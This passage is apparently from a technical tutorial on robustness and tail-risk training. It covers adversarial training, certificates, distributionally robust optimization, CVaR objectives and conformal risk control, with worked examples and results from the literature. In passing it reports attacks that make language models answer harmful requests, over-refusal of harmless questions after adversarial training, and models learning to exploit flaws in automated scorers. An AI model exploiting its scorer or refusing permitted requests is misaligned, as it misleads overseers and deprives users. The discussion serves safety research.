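Adversarial examples are harder to search for in text than in images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. The search has to either try replacing whole words or alter the model's internal activations instead of its input. The basic training loop is the same, and so is the question of whether the resulting robustness carries over to other attacks.

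*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first posted in 2024, tested whether adversarial training protects models against attacks they didn't see in training. Models trained against one automated attack also became much more resistant to a weaker, unseen one. The benefit was roughly proportional to their resistance to the original attack, regardless of model size. The researchers then changed the threat model by moving the attacker's text to a different part of the prompt. With the text in one new position, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the text in another position, no model kept much of its robustness.

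This is better than memorizing particular attacks, and it somewhat supports the argument for scale, since scale also affects how quickly adversarial training improves robustness. But moving the text is a minor change compared with what a real attacker can try. If that undoes most of the protection, a high score against the training attack is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can choose a different one.

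### Certificates

A certificate proves an upper bound on the inner maximum, whereas a search that finds a bad change gives only a lower bound, because it may have missed a worse one. If a loss as high as the upper bound would still mean a right answer, no change in the stated set makes the model fail.

Exact verification calculates the maximum itself. Many neural networks consist of units that output the weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But each unit whose state is uncertain doubles the number of possible combinations, so 50 such units give about $10^{15}$. Verification programs can rule out many combinations without checking them individually, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain units, so exact verification is mainly useful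 for small networks. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* rejects exact solutions as impractical for training, because they would require solving such a problem for every example in every pass over the data.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. Suppose that a network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5, and calculates

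$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

A positive output is correct. If each input may change by 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The output is then at least $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, which proves that no permitted change causes an error. If each input may change by 0.2, $h_1$ can fall to 0.6 and $h_2$ can rise to 0.4, so the method gives a lower limit of −0.2, which doesn't prove that the output stays positive. The true minimum is 0.2, so the network is still safe. The method's limit is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

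This slack tends to build up from layer to layer, so simple ranges can become useless for deep networks. Tighter methods, called convex relaxations, track some of the relations between units but need much more computation. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. The resulting network is provably robust, but according to the tutorial, ordinary adversarial training, which provides no proof, tends to give better accuracy both on unaltered inputs and against the best available attacks.

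Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, since it never looks inside them. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $s$ and that a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the same answer, where $p$ is more than half. For a given $p$, a flat boundary between answers is the worst case. Moving the input a distance $r$ straight toward that boundary lowers the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The answer therefore can't change as long as

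$$r < s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it is a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the network's boundaries, but only for the majority vote, not for the network's individual answers.

A developer can test only a sample of the possible noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as the overview *adversarial attacks and defenses* points out. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which certifies a distance of about $3.8s$. A million copies would extend this only to about $4.35s$. The distance combines the changes to all pixels, so if an attacker may alter every pixel, it covers only slight changes to each. For a picture with 3,072 values and noise of $s = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, 100,000 copies certify changes of up to 0.0069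 per value. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of about 0.031 per value for CIFAR-10. Certifying those would take noise of about 0.46, which would make most pictures hard to recognize.

For language models, the bigger difficulty is choosing the set of changes to certify against. Meaning doesn't change smoothly with small changes to the text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible ten-token insertions. A developer could certify that a model's answer stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms from a short list, but an attacker can make changes that aren't on the list.

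Most certificates also cover only inputs close to one particular input. If a developer reports that 60% of test pictures have a certificate, that figure is again an average over a sample, and a rare input outside the sample may have no protection. Christiano's standard would require a single proof covering every input that the model could plausibly receive. Such a proof is conceivable for a small controller with a few sensor readings, where a developer can state the full range of each reading and the outputs that must never occur.

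## Distributionally robust optimization

Adversarial training looks for the worst version of each training example, but it still averages over the examples, so a rare kind of input has little influence on the model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts the maximum outside the average. The developer states a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might face in use, and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

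$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective is the ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution over a set $S$ of inputs, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst input, so the objective becomes the worst-case loss over $S$. Practical choices of $\mathcal{Q}$ lie between these two extremes.

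### Three kinds of set

A divergence ball contains every reweighting of the training data that stays within a stated distance $\delta$ of the original. Suppose that an imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each case by a factor $t$. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists the two best-known measures of distance, the averages of $t \log t$ (the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence) and of $(t-1)^2$ (the chi-square divergence). For the chi-square divergence, as long as no factor falls to zero, the worst expected loss is

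$$\text{mean loss} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the loss}$$

Model B from the first section, which has one loss of 400 in 1,000 cases, has a mean loss of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 13.5. With $\delta = 0.01$, its worst expected loss is 2.2, mainly because the adversary raises the probability of the worst case from 0.1% to 0.4%. Model A loses 1 on every case, so its expected loss stays at 1 under any reweighting. Ordinary training would therefore choose Model B, while robust optimization chooses Model A even with this small ball. If the set instead limits the factor by which any case's probability can be multiplied, the worst expected loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

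A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move the data points. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where a chosen function measures the movement of each point. If that function is the squared distance and the average is limited to 0.01, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or move one example in 100 by 1 and leave the rest alone. Adversarial training usually limits the change to each example separately, so the adversary can't change a few examples more by leaving others alone.

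The third option is to divide the data into known groups, such as daytime and nighttime pictures, and let the adversary mix them in any proportion. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest expected loss. This set of mixtures allows large shifts, but only in the proportions of groups the developer has defined.

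### How the group version works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training procedure for groups that takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the model's current loss on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
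3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted sum of the group losses.

The original procedure draws one example at a time, but the principle is the same. Suppose 95% of the training pictures show daylight and 5% show night. The model's loss is 0.2 on day pictures and 1.0 on night pictures, both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 1, a large value that makes the changes easy to see. Step 2 moves the weights to 0.31 for day and 0.69 for night. If the next update changes the losses to 0.25 and 0.8, the weights become 0.21 and 0.79. The weight on night pictures keeps growing until the two losses are equal, perhaps at 0.45 each.

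The loss on the worst group has then fallen from 1.0 to 0.45, while the average has risen from 0.24 to 0.45. Ordinary training would not make this change, because day pictures count 19 times as much as night pictures in the average. Changing the weights gradually also matters, because Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. They prove that their version converges for convex losses, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

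### Turning a Wasserstein set into a penalty

For a neural network, finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is usually too hard. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit on movement with a price. The adversary may move the data any distance but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost. The problem then separates into one search per example. For an example $z_0$, the training loss becomes

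$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \max_z \big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}$$

where $c(z, z_0)$ is the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$. Training then follows the same loop as adversarial training.

Penalizing the adversary for moving an input makes the search for the worst case more reliable. Ordinary adversarial training can get stuck on a low peak of the loss and miss a higher one. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually, a large enough penalty makes the adversary's net gain curve downward everywhere, so it has a single peak. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $u$ raises the loss by $u + u^2$, and the penalty is $u^2$ multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 3, the net gain is $u - 2u^2$, which peaks at 0.125 when $u = 0.25$. With a weight of 1 or less, the net gain grows without limit and has no peak.

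The same calculation yields a certificate. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution and $W_c$ the Wasserstein distance. With high probability, for every radius $\rho$,

$$\max_{P:\, W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ allows for the limited size of the sample. If every input in the example starts with a loss of 0.1, the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.225. Moving them all by 0.25 costs 0.0625 on average. For that radius the bound, leaving out $\varepsilon_n$, is $3 \times 0.0625 + 0.225 = 0.4125$, which is exactly the loss after the move. At other radii the bound still holds but is looser.

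The certificates in the previous section show that no permitted change to a particular input causes an error. This certificate limits only an expected loss, and an expected loss of 0.41 is compatible with a loss of 400 on one input in 1,000. Sinha and colleagues also warn that $\varepsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical uses. Their guarantee requires networks with smooth units and a penalty high enough to keep the adversary's changes small. In their experiments, the method matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

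### Rare groups in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, a language model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. These are the results after tuning:

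| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ordinary training | 97.0% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Average accuracy, group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, fixed weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The fixed weights here were equal for all groups throughout training. For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always gives the same model as DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist for nonconvex losses.

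Group DRO did much worse with standard training settings. On CelebA, it and ordinary training both got only 41.1% of the worst group right. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little left to improve, even though the networks still failed on new pictures. Group DRO needed strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. For the two image tasks, the researchers raised the usual penalty on large parameters 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold, and for MultiNLI they stopped training early. Regularization did not help without group DRO. With the stronger penalty, ordinary training got only 21.3% of the worst group right on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

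This is a problem for the argument that a model which has mastered the common cases can improve only by learning the rare ones. These networks got the rare training examples right but didn't generalize to new examples of the same kind. They were small by today's standards, so current models may behave differently.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Later work found that much simpler methods achieved most of the gain. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on the same three datasets and a collection of online comments, trying up to 50 combinations of training settings for each method. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% with group reweighting and 80.5% with group DRO. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 78.8%, and each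 pass over the data took about a seventh of the time.

Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, its worst-group accuracy averaged 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding examples. Careful tuning also helped ordinary training, which reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds. All the methods used group labels to choose their settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points.

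Those labels are expensive to collect, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that group DRO can raise or lower worst-group accuracy depending on how the data is divided. Without group labels, the gains are small and unreliable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that don't use them on five tabular datasets. An ordinary network had an average worst-group score of 44.7. DRO scored 47.8 with a chi-square ball but only 43.2 with a KL ball, and both lowered the mean score by two to three points. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets.

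### Uses in language models

DRO has become a common way to choose training data for language models. *CausalMix* (2026) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that runs group DRO on a small model, treating each source of text as a group. The resulting weights determine the data mix for a much larger model. DoReMi compares the small model's loss on each source with a reference model's loss, because otherwise text that no model can predict well would get most of the weight.

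Noise remains a problem. *ProMix* (2026), which adapts the method to robots, found that the weights collapse onto a few noisy sources unless an extra term keeps them spread out. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case in DRO generally, and describes an earlier remedy that discards some of the highest-loss examples. That remedy is risky for safety because mislabeled examples and genuine catastrophes can both be rare cases with very high loss, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

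Other researchers apply DRO to training on human preferences, where the people who rate a model's answers may not want the same things as its users. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) used Wasserstein and KL balls and found that their models were more robust to changes in preferences than ordinarily trained ones. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained on one collection of preferences and tested on two others. DRO improved their models' predictions of which answers people prefer, most clearly on reasoning tasks.

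DRO can also direct training toward hard problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematical problems by how often the model currently solved them and gave more weight to the groups with high losses. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13%. This helps with hard problems that are common enough to be in the training set, but finding a rare catastrophe is a different task.

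The use closest to the safety problem combines DRO with adversarial training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, first search for changes that make a model answer harmful requests, then use a KL ball to give the worst cases more weight. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% compared with one form of adversarial training. There was less room for improvement where adversarial training already worked well. One version reduced the rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model's score on harmless questions fell to 65% because it refused too many. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that never succeeded on them could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

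### Failures that are missing from the data

The main objection to DRO as a safety method is that reweighting can't help with a failure that isn't in the data. The distributions in a divergence ball only reweight the training cases, so a missing failure has probability zero in all of them, however large the ball is. A random sample will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

Reweighting may achieve little even for failures that are in the data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied classifiers with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The adversary then does best by raising the probability of all the wrong answers by the same factor. It doesn't matter which cases the model gets wrong, only how many. For a chi-square ball and an ordinary error rate $R$, the worst-case error rate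 is

$$R + \sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$$

until it reaches 100%. With $\delta = 0.5$, a model with an error rate of 1% has a worst-case rate of 8.0%, and a model with an error rate of 2% has one of 11.9%. The model with the lower ordinary error rate always has the lower worst-case rate too, so DRO picks the same model as ordinary training would.

Hu and colleagues prove related results for the smoother losses that developers use to train classifiers in practice. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, at least one of the robust solutions makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data, a solution found with DRO could also be found by ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In all 12 of their comparisons, DRO with a KL ball and no groups had a higher error rate than ordinary training.

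The equivalence for error rates depends on treating every error as equally bad. Models A and B differ in how severe their errors are, so even a small ball changes the choice between them. A developer who wants DRO to guard against catastrophes therefore has to include severity in the loss. If the loss records only whether a catastrophe happened, DRO over a divergence ball only minimizes the ordinary failure probability.

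Hu and colleagues respond by letting the adversary reweight only whole groups. On the "adult" dataset, this reduced the error rate under the worst permitted mix of classes from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. But someone has to name the groups, so the method protects against shifts that people already expect. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) are more positive about DRO without named groups, reporting that it often did better on unknown subpopulations and on the worst cases in real tasks, though it sometimes needed more data. Their result concerns groups that are present in the data but unlabeled, and doesn't help with a failure that is absent from the data.

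Wasserstein sets include distributions with inputs that are missing from the data, but the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is useful only for small perturbations, so it doesn't cover a catastrophic input that resembles nothing in the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by searching for failures before they reweight, so their method depends on how well that search works.

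Developers can also generate the missing cases. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that language models stay vulnerable to simple rewordings because fixed training sets cover too little of natural language. They used a generative model to produce more varied prompts and trained adversarially on them, which made two open models considerably more robust than earlier methods had. They also prove that the adversarial risk on generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones in distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$, the bound is negligible for a largest loss of 400, but for a catastrophe with a loss of $10^9$ it is 2, which is more than the entire expected loss of model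 A or B.

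## Training on the worst fraction of cases

Distributionally robust optimization requires a developer to decide how far the data might shift, but few people have good intuitions about chi-square or Wasserstein distances. It is simpler to choose a fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%, and train on the average loss over that fraction, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). This gives rare failures much more influence than training on the mean does, but it uses data far less efficiently.

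### Value at risk and the average beyond it

CVaR comes from finance, as does value at risk (VaR), the simpler measure it builds on. VaR is a quantile of the loss. For a tail fraction $\alpha$, it is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases.

VaR doesn't reflect the size of losses in the tail, so at $\alpha = 1\%$ it favors model B despite B's loss of 400. The VaR of two combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, if two independent systems each have a 0.9% chance of losing 100, each has a VaR of 0 at the 1% level, but the chance that at least one fails is about 1.8%, so their combined VaR is 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give this as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another is that VaR is hard to minimize because it can have many local minima.

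They also found a convenient formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - t)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $(\ell - t)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. A small increase in $t$ raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the probability of a loss above $t$, divided by $\alpha$. The two effects cancel when that probability equals $\alpha$. The minimizing $t$ is therefore the VaR, and the minimum is the CVaR.

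For model B at $\alpha = 1\%$, take $t = 50$. Only the loss of 400 exceeds $t$, so the mean excess is $350/1{,}000 = 0.35$, and the formula gives $50 + 0.35/0.01 = 85$. Averaging the ten worst cases gives the same answer. Model A's CVaR is 1, so A is better by CVaR, while B is better by both expected loss and VaR. A has the lower CVaR at every tail fraction below 85%, not only at 1%.

The 1999 proof assumes that losses vary continuously. With a finite list of cases, the edge of the tail can fall in the middle of a group of equal losses. For example, the worst 0.5% of B's cases are the loss of 400 and four of the nine losses of 50, and the average of these five losses is 120. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to such cases, and the formula still gives the right answer.

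The formula is useful for training because a developer doesn't need to know the VaR in advance. Training can adjust $t$ along with the model's parameters:

1. Draw a batch of examples and calculate the loss on each.
2. Adjust the parameters to lower the losses that exceed $t$, giving each of them a weight of $1/\alpha$. The other examples have no effect.
3. Raise $t$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of the batch exceeded it, and lower $t$ if fewer did.

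If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the combined problem, but this doesn't help with neural networks.

### CVaR as protection against a shift

CVaR is also the highest expected loss that an adversary can cause by reweighting the cases, if no case's probability can rise by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\xi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[\xi\,\ell] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 \Big\}$$

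The adversary gives the worst cases the highest permitted weight $\xi$ until their total probability reaches 1. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the probability of each of model B's ten bad cases rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the expected loss becomes 85. If CVaR at the 1% level is low, the expected loss therefore stays low under any shift that makes no case more than 100 times as common.

The same cap limits how much a very rare catastrophe can raise CVaR. In an earlier example, a catastrophe with a loss of $10^9$ and a probability of $10^{-8}$ added 10 to the expected loss. It adds 1,000 to the CVaR at 1%, so avoiding it is easily worth an extra loss of 1 on every case. At a probability of $10^{-12}$, it adds only 0.1, which is less than the extra loss of 1, so minimizing CVaR favors accepting the risk. The tail fraction would have to be below 0.1% to reverse that choice.

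Like other kinds of reweighting, CVaR needs a loss that reflects severity. If the loss is 1 for every failure and 0 otherwise, a model with failure probability $R$ below $\alpha$ has a CVaR of $R/\alpha$, so CVaR ranks such models by failure probability alone.

### The cost in data

When training uses only the worst 1% of cases, a batch of 10,000 examples contains about 100 that affect the model. The direction of each training step is then about as uncertain as it would be with an ordinary batch of 100. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, describe this high variance as a well-known problem for small tail fractions.

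They reduce it with importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. This improved their results considerably, but a developer must first work out which cases are likely to be dangerous.

As in the rest of distributionally robust optimization, reweighting can't help with a failure that is missing from the sample, and $n$ examples will probably miss any failure much rarer than one in $n$. Choosing a smaller tail fraction $\alpha$ doesn't solve this, because once $\alpha$ is down to $1/n$, the sample's CVaR is its largest loss.

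### Learning from the worst episodes

In reinforcement learning, a case is a whole episode, and the agent's own behavior affects which episodes occur. Tamar and colleagues run $N$ episodes, sort them by total reward and keep the worst $\alpha N$. They then make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's reward fell below the threshold for this group. An ordinary learning rule applied to the worst episodes without subtracting this threshold from each reward can have an arbitrarily large error. Tamar and colleagues proved that their method converges to a local optimum, and they used it to train a Tetris player.

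Planning is also harder with CVaR. Standard planning methods work backward from the end, which is possible because the best plan from a given position doesn't depend on how the agent got there. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this fails for CVaR. Whether a further loss of 50 puts an episode among the worst 1% depends on how much the agent has already lost. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples showing that always choosing the action with the best CVaR from the current position doesn't solve the problem either. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) cite a proof that it is enough to track the current position and the total loss so far.

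Chow and colleagues also prove that, over a sequence of events, the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by multiplying each event's probability by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most $1/\alpha$. At the 1% level, the adversary could make one unlucky event 100 times as likely, or each of two successive events ten times as likely. An agent trained to have a low CVaR in a simulator is therefore also protected if the simulator somewhat underestimates the chance of bad luck.

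A less obvious problem with training only on bad episodes is that the agent may never learn from its successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and illustrates it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard demands an average of 32 points. The short route has the highest average score, but the long route does best over the worst 5% of episodes.

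With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned the long route. It took that route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes went well, so none of them was among the worst 5% used for training. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and they all scored −32. Because the scores were tied, the agent couldn't learn from these episodes how to improve, and learning stopped. Larger batches don't help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst quarter of episodes are tied, an agent trained on the worst 5%, with 400 episodes per batch, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping this plateau within a million training steps.

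The remedy has two parts. Training starts with all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, so the agent sees successful strategies early on. A sampler also learns which conditions are dangerous and produces them more often, such as mazes with expensive guards. The agent needed both parts to learn the long route. With only the sampler, it did not discover that route, and with only the gradual narrowing, it learned the short one.

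In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The combined method reduced the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes by 28%, and it avoided the rare crashes that still occurred after ordinary training. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1%.

This is encouraging evidence that training can target a 1% tail, but the designers had to specify which conditions the sampler could vary, such as how often the other car brakes. The sampler can't make a failure-causing condition more common if nobody thinks to include it. Wasted data also remains a problem. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists discarded episodes and vanishing learning signals as limitations of the standard method. It adds that another proposed remedy, mixing a cautious policy with an ordinary one, works mainly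 when the two would act alike in most situations.

### Tail-risk training for language models

Developers usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average score, so many good answers can offset a terrible one. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) instead train on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. Following Greenberg and colleagues, they start with the whole batch and gradually narrow it to those answers.

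Risk-averse training was tested on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures are averages over only three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In two other tasks, risk-averse training produced less toxic text than ordinary RLHF, with much less variation between runs. In a single run on the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the score on the most negative openings was −1.51 with ordinary RLHF and −1.11 with risk-averse training.

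The method updates the model on the worst answers without subtracting the tail threshold, which is close to the shortcut Tamar and colleagues warned about. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold $t$ for each prompt. They also train a single model whose users can choose the tail fraction after training. The fraction varies between 10% and 90% during training, and a small set of extra parameters adjusts the model to it.

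Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. The table compares the adjustable model with models trained by Chaudhary's method at fixed tail fractions. The safety scores measure harmlessness, and the review scores are the probability that a continuation is positive. Higher is better for both.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
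|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On safety, training on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail without lowering the broader average. On film reviews, training on nearly all the answers raised the broad average but left the worst fifth below the untrained model's level, a failure that an average can hide. Training on the worst 10% repaired the tail but apparently lowered the average somewhat. That drop may be due to chance, because the review scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 between runs. Telling the untrained model in its prompt how cautious to be raised its worst-20% safety score to only 0.98.

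These experiments show that the objective can improve the bad end of ordinary behavior, but a 10% tail is far larger than the failure rates that matter for catastrophes. The objective gives no answer more than ten times its usual weight, and a harmful answer that occurs once in a million attempts will still be missing from almost every batch. Automated models also provided nearly all the scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit the flaws of such a scorer. The objective is also partly an average, because it calculates the CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. A single prompt that always leads to disaster may therefore barely affect the total.

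### Controlling risk after training

Instead of changing the model, a developer can adjust something around it, such as how strictly a filter blocks its answers. Conformal risk control sets the filter with $n$ test examples that played no part in training. It requires a loss between 0 and $C$ that never rises as the filter gets stricter. The developer chooses the most permissive setting for which

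$$\frac{\text{total loss on the } n \text{ examples} + C}{n+1} \le r$$

The expected loss on a new example from the same distribution is then at most $r$. The bound holds because the new example is equally likely to be any one of the $n+1$ examples, and adding $C$ accounts for the largest possible loss on it.

Suppose a harmful answer that gets past the filter counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0. With 9,999 examples and a target of 0.1%, at most nine harmful answers may get through in the test. Even if none get through, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is one in 10,000. A guarantee of one in a billion would take about a billion examples. Like a generalization bound, the guarantee covers only an average over inputs from the tested distribution.

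Snell and colleagues' quantile risk control bounds other parts of the loss distribution. The simplest upper bound on a quantile is the largest loss in the sample. With 3,000 independent examples, a developer can be 95% confident that the 99.9% quantile is no higher than that loss.

CVaR is harder to bound because it also depends on losses larger than any in the sample. If 100,000 test answers all have a loss of zero, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, at 95% confidence. If the loss from a failure is at most 400, the CVaR at 1% is then no more than about 1.2. If the loss can reach $10^9$, the bound is about three million, which is too high to be useful.

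### A scale from the average to the worst case

CVaR is one of several objectives with a dial that runs from the average loss to the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a $q$-norm. It raises each loss to the power $q$, averages the results and takes the $q$-th root:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell^q]\big)^{1/q}$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average, and as $q$ grows the largest losses dominate. A soft maximum, $\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$, behaves similarly as $t$ grows. Model A scores 1 on all of these measures at every setting, while model B's scores range from 0.85 to 400:

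| Objective | Average | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.85 (all cases) | 8.5 (worst 10%), 85 (worst 1%) | 400 (worst 0.1%) |
| $q$-norm | 0.85 ($q = 1$) | 13.5 ($q = 2$), 200 ($q = 10$) | 400 ($q = \infty$) |
| Soft maximum | 0.85 ($t$ near 0) | 5.8 ($t = 0.01$), 331 ($t = 0.1$) | 400 ($t = \infty$) |

CVaR's parameter is the easiest to interpret because it is a share of cases. Robey and colleagues point out that the right values of $q$ and $t$ are hard to choose, and that training with a soft maximum becomes unstable when $t$ is large.

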